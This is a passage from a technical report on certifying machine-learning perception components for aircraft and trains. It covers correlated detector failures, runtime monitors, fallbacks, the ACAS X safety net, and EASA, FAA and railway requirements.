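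If 5% of each detector's failures have a cause that defeats the other one too, the joint rate is

0.05 × 10⁻³ + (0.95 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵.

That is 50 times the rate for independent detectors, and only 20 times lower than the rate for a single detector. A third detector with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared failures alone contribute 5 × 10⁻⁵. Gottschalk and colleagues give a similar formula, ρp + p², where p is the failure rate of one channel and ρ is the correlation between the two channels' failures. The pair gets most of the benefit of independence only if ρ is about as small as p, which is 0.001 here.

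A second channel also affects how often the train brakes for nothing. If each detector gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 images, whether or not there is an obstacle, and the errors are independent, the result depends on how the system combines the answers:

| Rule | Obstacles missed | Needless braking on a clear track |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Brake if either of two reports an obstacle | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
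| Brake only if both do | 2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Brake if at least two of three do | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

### Why models fail together

Two models can fail on the same inputs even if nothing connects them, because some inputs are hard for both. Suppose one obstacle in 100 is hard to see, and each detector misses 9% of those but only 0.01% of the others. Each then misses about one obstacle in 1,000 overall. Even if the detectors err independently on the hard obstacles, both detectors miss the same 0.8% of them, or 8 × 10⁻⁵ of all obstacles. Training on similar data makes this worse, since if one collection of images has no pale coats, the other probably has none either.

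Delseny and colleagues list several ways to make channels differ, including their training data, type of model, sensors and hardware. Gottschalk and colleagues measured how much some of these help. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects and calculated the correlation between their errors:

| What differed between the two networks | Letters | Objects |
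|---|---|---|
| Nothing except chance variation in training | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Architecture and method of setting the starting values | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Training images | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| All of these | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Using a different architecture made almost no difference. Even in the last row, where each network misread about 10% of letters, a letter that one network misread had a 62% chance of being misread by the other. When both networks misread a letter, comparing their answers could still reveal the error if the answers differ. An obstacle detector has only two possible answers, so if both channels are wrong, they agree.

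Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the test images by how uncertain the networks were. For the images the networks were most confident about, the correlation between their errors was close to 1. Some of these shared errors may come from wrong labels in the dataset, which would make two correct answers look like a shared mistake.

Penalising shared errors during training pushed the correlation below 0.3 but cut average accuracy on letters from 91% to about 72%. Using different views of the same object worked better. When each of five networks was shown a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25, but all five still failed together on about 3% of digits. That is roughly 30 times the rate expected from their separate error rates if their failures were independent.

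These networks were far less accurate than anything a railway would install, and a camera and a radar differ more than two views of a digit do, so we can't infer from these figures how often real channels fail together. But the figures are a good reason not to assume independence without evidence. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, so the reduction from 3 million obstacles to a few thousand is lost.

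### Six detectors on a freight train

The freight-train obstacle detector that Gleirscher and colleagues designed relies heavily on independent channels. Each of its three modules has two channels, one neural and one conventional, with separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring. The two channels do not communicate. If their distance estimates differ, the module uses the shorter one. A voter stops the train unless all three modules report a clear track.

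The calculated hazard rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour holds only if all six channels fail independently. If 5% of each channel's misses had a cause common to all six, then at the same miss rate of 0.04 and two demands a day, those misses alone would produce

(2/24) × 0.05 × 0.04 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour,

which is 1,700 times the limit of 10⁻⁷. To stay within it, at most one in 33,000 of a channel's misses could be common to all six.

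Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing whether the channels are independent. They would identify the pixels that mattered most to each channel's answer and use a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets of pixels are statistically related. If they are, engineers have to retrain the network or change its structure. The test could reveal that both channels judge images in a similar way, but two channels could rely on different pixels and still both miss a man in front of a low sun. A test that finds no relationship also rules out only a dependence strong enough to show up in the sample, and a dependence that causes one shared miss in 33,000 is very weak.

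They accept that bad weather can blind every camera at once. They expect at least one channel in a module to detect this, because fog produces a run of identical images without shapes, and snow or a sandstorm produces something like white noise. The train then makes an emergency stop. Glare that hides one person but leaves the rest of the scene visible would produce neither pattern.

Any of the six channels can stop the train, which keeps the miss rate low but causes more needless stops. If each channel raised a false alarm once in 100 hours, independently of the others, the train would make a needless emergency stop about every 17 hours.

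EN 50129, a European railway safety standard, accepts this kind of redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore base their case on ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that lets engineers include a trained network's remaining systematic errors.

### Monitors that reject suspicious outputs

A runtime monitor doesn't repeat the component's task. It looks for signs that an output is unreliable and blocks it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three kinds on a network that finds the runway in an image taken during landing:

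- An operating-domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and angle with the approach the designers specified. It catches use outside the intended conditions, provided another sensor measures them.
- An out-of-distribution monitor compares four properties of the image, such as brightness and the number of edges, with the training images. It catches unusual images, whether or not the network can handle them.
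- A model-scope monitor compares values inside the network with those recorded during correct detections. It looks for signs of an error, including errors on ordinary images.

They measured the results with three quantities that Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed. These are the safety gain (wrong outputs rejected), the residual hazard (wrong outputs accepted) and the availability cost (correct outputs rejected). On 2,212 simulated images, 20.2% of which the network got wrong, the monitors performed as follows:

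| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out of distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors halved the number of wrong images that got through, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have removed 8.2 percentage points of wrong images, nearly as many as the 9.7 the monitors removed. About 18% of the images they accepted were still wrong. The model-scope monitor was clearly better than chance, but the other two were barely better. The operating-domain monitor is still useful because it keeps the component within the conditions for which engineers have test results. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability is too low for safety-critical use.

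In a fault tree, a monitor belongs under an "and" gate, because a wrong output does harm only if the model errs and the monitor accepts the result:

P(wrong output accepted) = P(model errs) × P(monitor accepts, given that the model errs).

For the three monitors together, this is 0.202 × 0.52 ≈ 0.105. Engineers have to measure the second factor on the model's own errors, and it varies greatly with their cause. When Dario and colleagues blurred the images as if the camera were moderately out of focus, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image, so it caught every error. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network got 38.6% of images wrong and the same monitor caught only about a sixth of those errors. An engineer who used the first result in the fault tree would be assuming that the monitor catches every error.

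These figures are also rates per image, and an aircraft takes many images on one approach. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, recommends evaluating a monitor within the whole system. Engineers can run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the accidents it prevents and the unnecessary interventions it makes.

### Refusing to answer

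A component can also catch ambiguous inputs by refusing to answer when its output is uncertain, for example when its score is low or when conformal prediction returns both "clear" and "person". In the earlier example of a calibrated classifier, refusing the 1,000 answers with a score of 0.90 would remove about 100 errors and discard 900 correct answers. It would miss the 90 errors among the other 9,000 answers, which are 47% of all errors, and this percentage is the figure to use in the "and" gate.

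Refusing to answer when confidence is low does not prevent confident mistakes. The results for letters and objects suggest that a second network may not catch them either, since the networks shared nearly all their most confident errors.

Each refusal also counts in another branch of the fault tree, as an announced loss of the function. This is usually less severe than an unnoticed wrong output, but its rate is still limited. For the aircraft detector that Cima and colleagues analysed, an announced loss is hazardous if the aircraft flies itself and another aircraft poses a threat, so it may occur at most once in ten million flight hours. A component that refuses one image in ten would far exceed that limit unless later images or another sensor filled the gap.

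### Switching to a conventional function

Delseny and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a decision block switches from a neural network to a simpler controller, which performs less well but comes with stronger assurance. It can protect only against errors that the monitor detects. The system fails if the monitor accepts a wrong output, or if it rejects an output and the fallback then fails:

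P(failure) ≈ e × m + r × f,

where e is the model's error rate, m is the share of those errors that the monitor misses, r is the share of all demands that it rejects, and f is the failure rate of the fallback on those demands.

Suppose the model errs on one demand in 1,000, the monitor misses 10% of those errors and rejects 5% of all demands, and the fallback fails once in 1,000. The system then fails on

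10⁻³ × 0.1 + 0.05 × 10⁻³ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of demands.

A stricter monitor might miss only 1% of errors but reject 30% of demands. The failure rate would rise to 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ because the system would depend on the fallback so often. False alarms can therefore reduce safety as well as availability. The fallback may also fail more often than average on rejected demands if the conditions that cause network errors are difficult for the fallback too.

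### Storing every known error

For aircraft collision avoidance, engineers have found a way to guard against a neural network's errors without estimating any of these probabilities. ACAS X, a new generation of collision-avoidance systems, takes its advice from a precomputed table that lists the best manoeuvre for each combination of positions, speeds and other conditions. Even a heavily reduced version of the table needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory, while a current flight management computer may have about half a gigabyte. A neural network can compress the table, but it gets some entries wrong.

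Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, store those entries separately. They built and tested the method for two simplified, open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents:

1. Train the network on every entry in the full table. Memorising the data, normally a fault, is the aim here.
2. Run the network on every entry again and compare its advice with the table's.
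3. Put each entry that the network gets wrong into a small table, together with the correct advice. This is the safety net.
4. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest entry. If it is in the small table, use the stored advice. Otherwise, use the network's.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the full table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
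| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the small table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A network that gives wrong advice for one entry in 45 would be unacceptable on its own. Combined with the small table, it agrees with the full table on every entry. This protection requires no proof of independence, because the small table lists all the network's errors, and it doesn't reduce availability, because the system always answers. Each answer took less than 60 microseconds on a workstation, and ACAS X needs one per second.

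The guarantee applies only to the table's entries, and the turning table has only one bearing about every nine degrees. The original system interpolates between entries instead of rounding to the nearest, so the two systems may give different advice there. Christensen and colleagues report that earlier researchers proved agreement across whole regions between entries, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. The simplified turning system also fixes the speed of both aircraft, and a table covering the full range of operation would have about 10,000 times as many entries per network. Agreement with the table also does not protect against a wrong sensor reading or poor advice in the table itself.

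The method works because engineers already had a conventional solution whose only problem was its size. For a train's camera, nobody can list every possible image, let alone the correct answer for each.

### When there is nothing to fall back on

Delseny and colleagues point out that engineers generally use machine learning where no other method performs as well. Dario and colleagues see no straightforward alternative to neural networks for computer vision. Gleirscher and colleagues assume a conventional channel for detecting obstacles, but they give it the same miss rate as the network, 0.04, so neither could run the train alone. Designers may have to use a fallback that does a different job, such as satellite guidance for an aircraft that normally lands by camera.

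Detecting a failure is also useless if the system cannot reach a safe state in time. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so a pilotless one that loses its camera guidance just before touchdown needs another source of position to climb away safely. With ten seconds left, a collision-avoidance system that gives no advice may be as dangerous as one that gives wrong advice.

A freight train travelling at 120 kilometres per hour needs about 1,100 metres to stop, assuming it brakes at 0.5 m/s². If fog suddenly obscures its cameras' view, an emergency stop is safe only if those 1,100 metres are clear. A detector that recognises obstacles only up to 300 metres away cannot establish that, however good its monitor is. At 60 kilometres per hour, the same train stops in about 280 metres, so the railway could make the stop safe by halving the speed.

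## What do aviation and railway authorities require of learned components?

Aircraft and trains must meet binding safety rules whether their functions are programmed or learned from data, but those rules contain very little that is specific to trained models. As of December 2026, the aviation documents written for such models are guidance, plans, proposals or drafts, and railways have even less.

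### What EASA asks for

EASA's concept paper is the most detailed of these documents. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA says that the paper is not definitive guidance and that following it does not guarantee approval. The paper can still affect a certification project, because EASA may refer to it in a certification review item, a formal document used to raise questions specific to that project.

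EASA sorts applications by how much authority the person keeps. At Level 1 the system only informs or advises. At Level 2 it can act on its own, but a person can intervene in every action. At Level 3 a person can override it only when safety requires, or nobody is involved. This scale is separate from the development assurance level, which depends on severity. EASA classifies a system by its full capability, so Pai's no-entry sign detector would probably be Level 1 if it only gives an alert and Level 2 if it can also apply the brakes.

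Under the central safety objective, SA-01, applicants are to carry out a safety assessment that addresses the specifics of machine learning. EASA wants to change the existing process as little as possible, but it makes one large change. It confirms that engineers do not quantify the reliability of conventional software. When the safety case for a learned component needs numbers, however, EASA wants the performance metrics to give "a conservative estimation of the probability of occurrence" of each failure mode.

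EASA wants a numerical failure probability for the learned component, though not in every project. It doesn't claim to know how to get a reliable one. In a footnote, it acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs more research, and cites the white paper by Delseny and colleagues.

### From a test score to a probability

EASA gives an example of how the calculation might go, in nine steps:

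1. Describe the model's inputs and outputs, and the conventional software before and after it.
2. List the ways the component can fail, such as missing a sign or reporting one that isn't there.
3. Choose metrics and set provisional thresholds for them.
4. Work out how each metric translates into the probability of a failure.
5. Bound the generalisation gap, the difference between the model's error on the data used to develop it and its error on new data. Use the bound to add a margin to the required performance.
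6. Recalculate the failure probability with the margin included.
7. Show how the software after the model changes that probability.
8. Study the inputs with the largest errors, find out whether they cluster in part of the operational design domain, and restrict or protect the system there.
9. Write the resulting safety requirements.

Suppose the sign detector misses 8% of the training images that show a sign, and engineers bound the generalisation gap at two percentage points. Steps 5 and 6 give a miss rate of 10% per image. If errors are independent, the rule in step 7 that six of 12 images must contain a detection reduces this to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per sign. In the earlier example of poor light, the same 10% per image gave 7.7 × 10⁻³ per sign, about 150 times as many missed signs.

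EASA tells engineers who duplicate a function in two independent items to check that the items' errors are uncorrelated. It gives no such warning in step 7, where it says only that later processing usually improves performance. An applicant could follow the example closely and still get a figure that is far too low. Step 8 might reveal the problem, because errors cluster in poor light, but only if somebody has recorded the lighting conditions.

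For step 5, EASA accepts a bound based on the model's complexity or one based on evaluation with separate data. The first kind can require an impossible number of samples, such as the figure of 10¹⁵ from Delseny and colleagues. If the margin is too large, EASA suggests constraining the training more tightly or changing the system's architecture. It also warns that these bounds apply to average errors over all inputs.

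EASA suggests defining the measured error with "application-specific quantities commensurate with the safety hazard" and leaves the choice of quantity to the applicant. For the sign detector, this could mean counting misses separately from false alarms. The safety assessment contains nothing closer to a harm function than this suggestion.

### The domain and what lies outside it

For a learned component, the domain description must largely take the place of the written specification used for ordinary software. Christensen and colleagues summarise the demands as measurable generalisation bounds, verification against a formal specification, and evidence that the model stays stable throughout the domain, including in unusual cases. They add that testing on a finite set cannot by itself satisfy these demands.

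According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA's objectives DM-08 and LM-16 require applicants to show that the data are representative and that verification covers every dimension of the domain without a safety gap. EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking how much data each contains and how stable the model is there. Ten conditions with five bands each give 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, boxes. Most would probably contain no real images, and many would describe weather that never occurs, so an applicant has to justify which ones can stay empty.

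Inputs will still sometimes come from outside the domain, for example after a sensor fails. EASA expects the system to detect this and either keep working through another function or bring the aircraft into safe operation. It acknowledges that checking whether an input is inside the domain is much harder for images than for a few sensor readings.

EASA also wants applicants to list every source of uncertainty and separate epistemic uncertainty, which more information could reduce, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or inconsistent labels. Applicants must include aleatory uncertainty conservatively in any numerical assessment. They are supposed to address epistemic uncertainty by meeting the objectives for building datasets and training the model.

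This division leaves some of the most important doubts out of the failure probability. If a detector's developers have no images of snow, that is epistemic uncertainty, and under this scheme it is a reason to collect snow images rather than to raise the failure probability. That is sensible if they can collect enough, but if they find only a few, the safety case needs another way to represent the remaining uncertainty.

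### A limit on how much can depend on the model

EASA's most effective protection may be its restriction on the severity of failures. Initially, it will not accept learned components that contain items at development assurance level A or B, the levels associated with catastrophic and hazardous failures. Applicants also may not reduce the assurance level of items inside the component. EASA attributes the limit to little operational experience and a lack of accepted methods for the most demanding objectives, and says it will revisit the limit later.

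Durand and colleagues treat failure of the runway detector as only a major condition, so the detector would fit within this limit. The traffic detector studied by Cima and colleagues would fit less easily, because losing it without warning can be hazardous or even catastrophic. Its designers would need other protections to lower the level required of the learned component.

The limit also keeps the required evidence closer to what engineers can collect. The objective for a major condition is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, which takes about 300,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate with 95% confidence. A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year could record that in one year, but they would need a hundred years to demonstrate the objective for a hazardous condition.

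EASA wants in-service monitoring to reveal "safety margin erosion", but it does not say how large the margin should be. Its general standard is that the risk should be no higher than with an equivalent traditional system, which is difficult to apply to camera functions that no traditional system can perform.

### From guidance to rules

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but it applies to aviation mainly through aviation law. Its Article 108 amends the regulation under which EASA operates. EASA published its first proposal in response, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026).

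EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI sets out general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, that EASA had not yet answered them, and that the second proposal was still to come. Until both are adopted, applicants have a good idea of the topics the rules will cover but don't know the final requirements.

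In June 2026, EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It extends the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge). EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August and described this issue as the last concept paper in its current plan.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog essay on the draft's introductory chapters, explains that safety assessments have traditionally covered what happens when a system fails, without giving credit for accidents it prevents. Under the draft's "net safety benefit", a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and an EASA board would decide each case.

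This would correct an imbalance, because a list of failures includes the collisions a traffic detector causes but not the ones it prevents. A detector that prevents ten collisions for each one it causes is worth having. But the benefit is also an estimate, and it may come from the same simulations and test data as the failure probability. If those data leave out a dangerous condition, the applicant could overstate the benefit and so develop the component less rigorously.

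Issue 02 of EASA's guidance includes partial applications to a visual landing system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing. EASA uses these examples to check whether its objectives are achievable, not to approve the systems.

### The FAA and the industry standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing methods, not a rule or an accepted way of complying with one. It distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. It favours starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards, but does not set a failure probability for models.

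The main industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is still unfinished. A joint committee of SAE International (G-34) and EUROCAE (WG-114) has been working on it since 2019. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish it in June 2026, but in October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material and worked examples are due in June 2027.

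SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides that the committee presented to the FAA, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The draft covers only models that are trained on labelled data and no longer learn in service, and it excludes human factors and information security. Applicants still carry out the usual functional hazard assessment. If the assessment requires a level above C for an airborne component, they cannot use the standard. For ground software in air traffic management, the draft allows software assurance level 2, one level beyond what EASA's guidance currently allows.

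The slides view failure differently from EASA. They say a deployed model "is software and is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, and the committee treats only the supporting hardware as subject to random failure. Yet the slides also equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and acceptance of errors.

These statements are consistent if "correct" means that the model meets its requirements, including a permitted error rate. A sign detector that misses 9% of images would then be correct under a limit of 10%. But it would still be unclear whether the 9% also belongs in the fault tree, where Pai and EASA would put it. The draft received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot, so the wording may well have changed since.

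### Three routes for a railway

European railways have no counterpart to the concept paper. A company that wants to introduce a learned obstacle detector must start from the common safety method, Regulation 402/2013, which is binding but has no provisions specific to machine learning. The company first identifies all reasonably foreseeable hazards. For each significant one, it chooses among the three ways of showing that the risk is acceptable, and an independent body assesses the result.

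The first is to follow a code of practice. The code must be relevant to the hazard, and it must either be widely recognised in the railway industry or be justified by the company to the assessor. This suits a brake valve but not yet the part of an obstacle detector that decides whether a shape is a person, because no established railway code covers how to control the hazard of a wrong decision.

EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023 as the European standard for railway software, is designed for software that people specify and write. It does not provide a complete process for selecting training data or accepting a trained model. EN 50128 advised against artificial intelligence at every safety integrity level, but only as a technique for correcting faults while a program runs. It neither prohibited using a model to recognise obstacles nor explained how to approve one.

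The second route is to compare the new system with a reference system, which must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval. The reference system must also have similar functions and interfaces, and work under similar operating and environmental conditions. The first learned detector of its kind has no such reference system. The nearest comparison is a human driver, but the figures for drivers conflict, and drivers make different mistakes from camera-based detectors.

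The approval of one detector may not support the approval of the next. Unlike brake valves of the same design, which fail in much the same ways, two networks of the same design can miss different people if their training data differ. The comparison is stronger when an unchanged detector is moved to another line, provided that the lighting, speeds and obstacles are similar.

That leaves explicit risk estimation for the detection function, though the company can use the other routes for the train's brakes and wiring. Under the regulation, the estimate may be in words or numbers. The method must reflect the system and all its operating modes, and the results must be accurate enough to support a decision. Minor changes in the assumptions must not produce significantly different requirements.

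This last condition is hard for learned components to meet. The freight-train detector of Gleirscher and colleagues, for example, exceeds its limit if more than about one in 33,000 of each channel's misses has a cause common to all six channels. Nobody can verify the assumption that common causes are this rare, so an assessor could reasonably reject an estimate that depends heavily on it.

Companies can use the harmonised target of 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁷ failures per hour where it fits the accident, but the regulation does not specify whether a model's wrong answers count towards it. Braband and Schäbe's proposal to give the model part of the random-failure budget is one unofficial answer. The AI Act may eventually lead to more specific rules, because the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account under Article 106 when it writes future railway rules on AI safety components.

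### What each sector leaves open

The documents differ in how far they deal with the four parts of the problem:

| Document | Events | Probability | Harm | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 (guidance) | Asks for failure modes and a response to inputs outside the domain | Asks for a conservative estimate where the assessment is numerical | Uses existing severity classes and asks for an error measure that fits the hazard | Asks for a margin based on the generalisation gap, but sets no size |
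| ARP6983 / ED-324 (draft, as presented in 2025) | Relies on the usual hazard assessment | Sets performance thresholds, but treats the model as correct or incorrect | Uses existing classes and stops at level C for aircraft | Sets no numerical reserve |
| FAA roadmap (plan) | Relies on existing processes | Sets no method for models | Relies on existing processes | Sets none |
| Common safety method (binding) | Requires all reasonably foreseeable hazards | Offers targets, but no way to measure a model | Bases targets on the type of accident | Requires a stable estimate, but no reserve |
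| EN 50716 (published standard) | Relies on the system's hazard analysis | Uses integrity levels instead of a rate for software | Receives the level from the system's analysis | Sets none |

Aviation is ahead of railways mainly because EASA has specified which questions an applicant must answer. Railways have a legal route that can accommodate new technology, but the applicant has to supply almost the entire argument. For instance, the safe.trAIn project's objective of 1% per demand depends on how the project defines a demand, and an assessor might define it differently.

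The definition matters in aviation too, since 15,000 recorded approaches are of little use if the authority expects evidence from another kind of airport. EASA advises authorities to hold early, non-binding technical discussions and to ask about the intended function, its limits, the data and in-service monitoring before discussing detailed approval. These early discussions would be a good time to agree on a learned component's operational profile and unit of failure, before anyone pays for the recordings.
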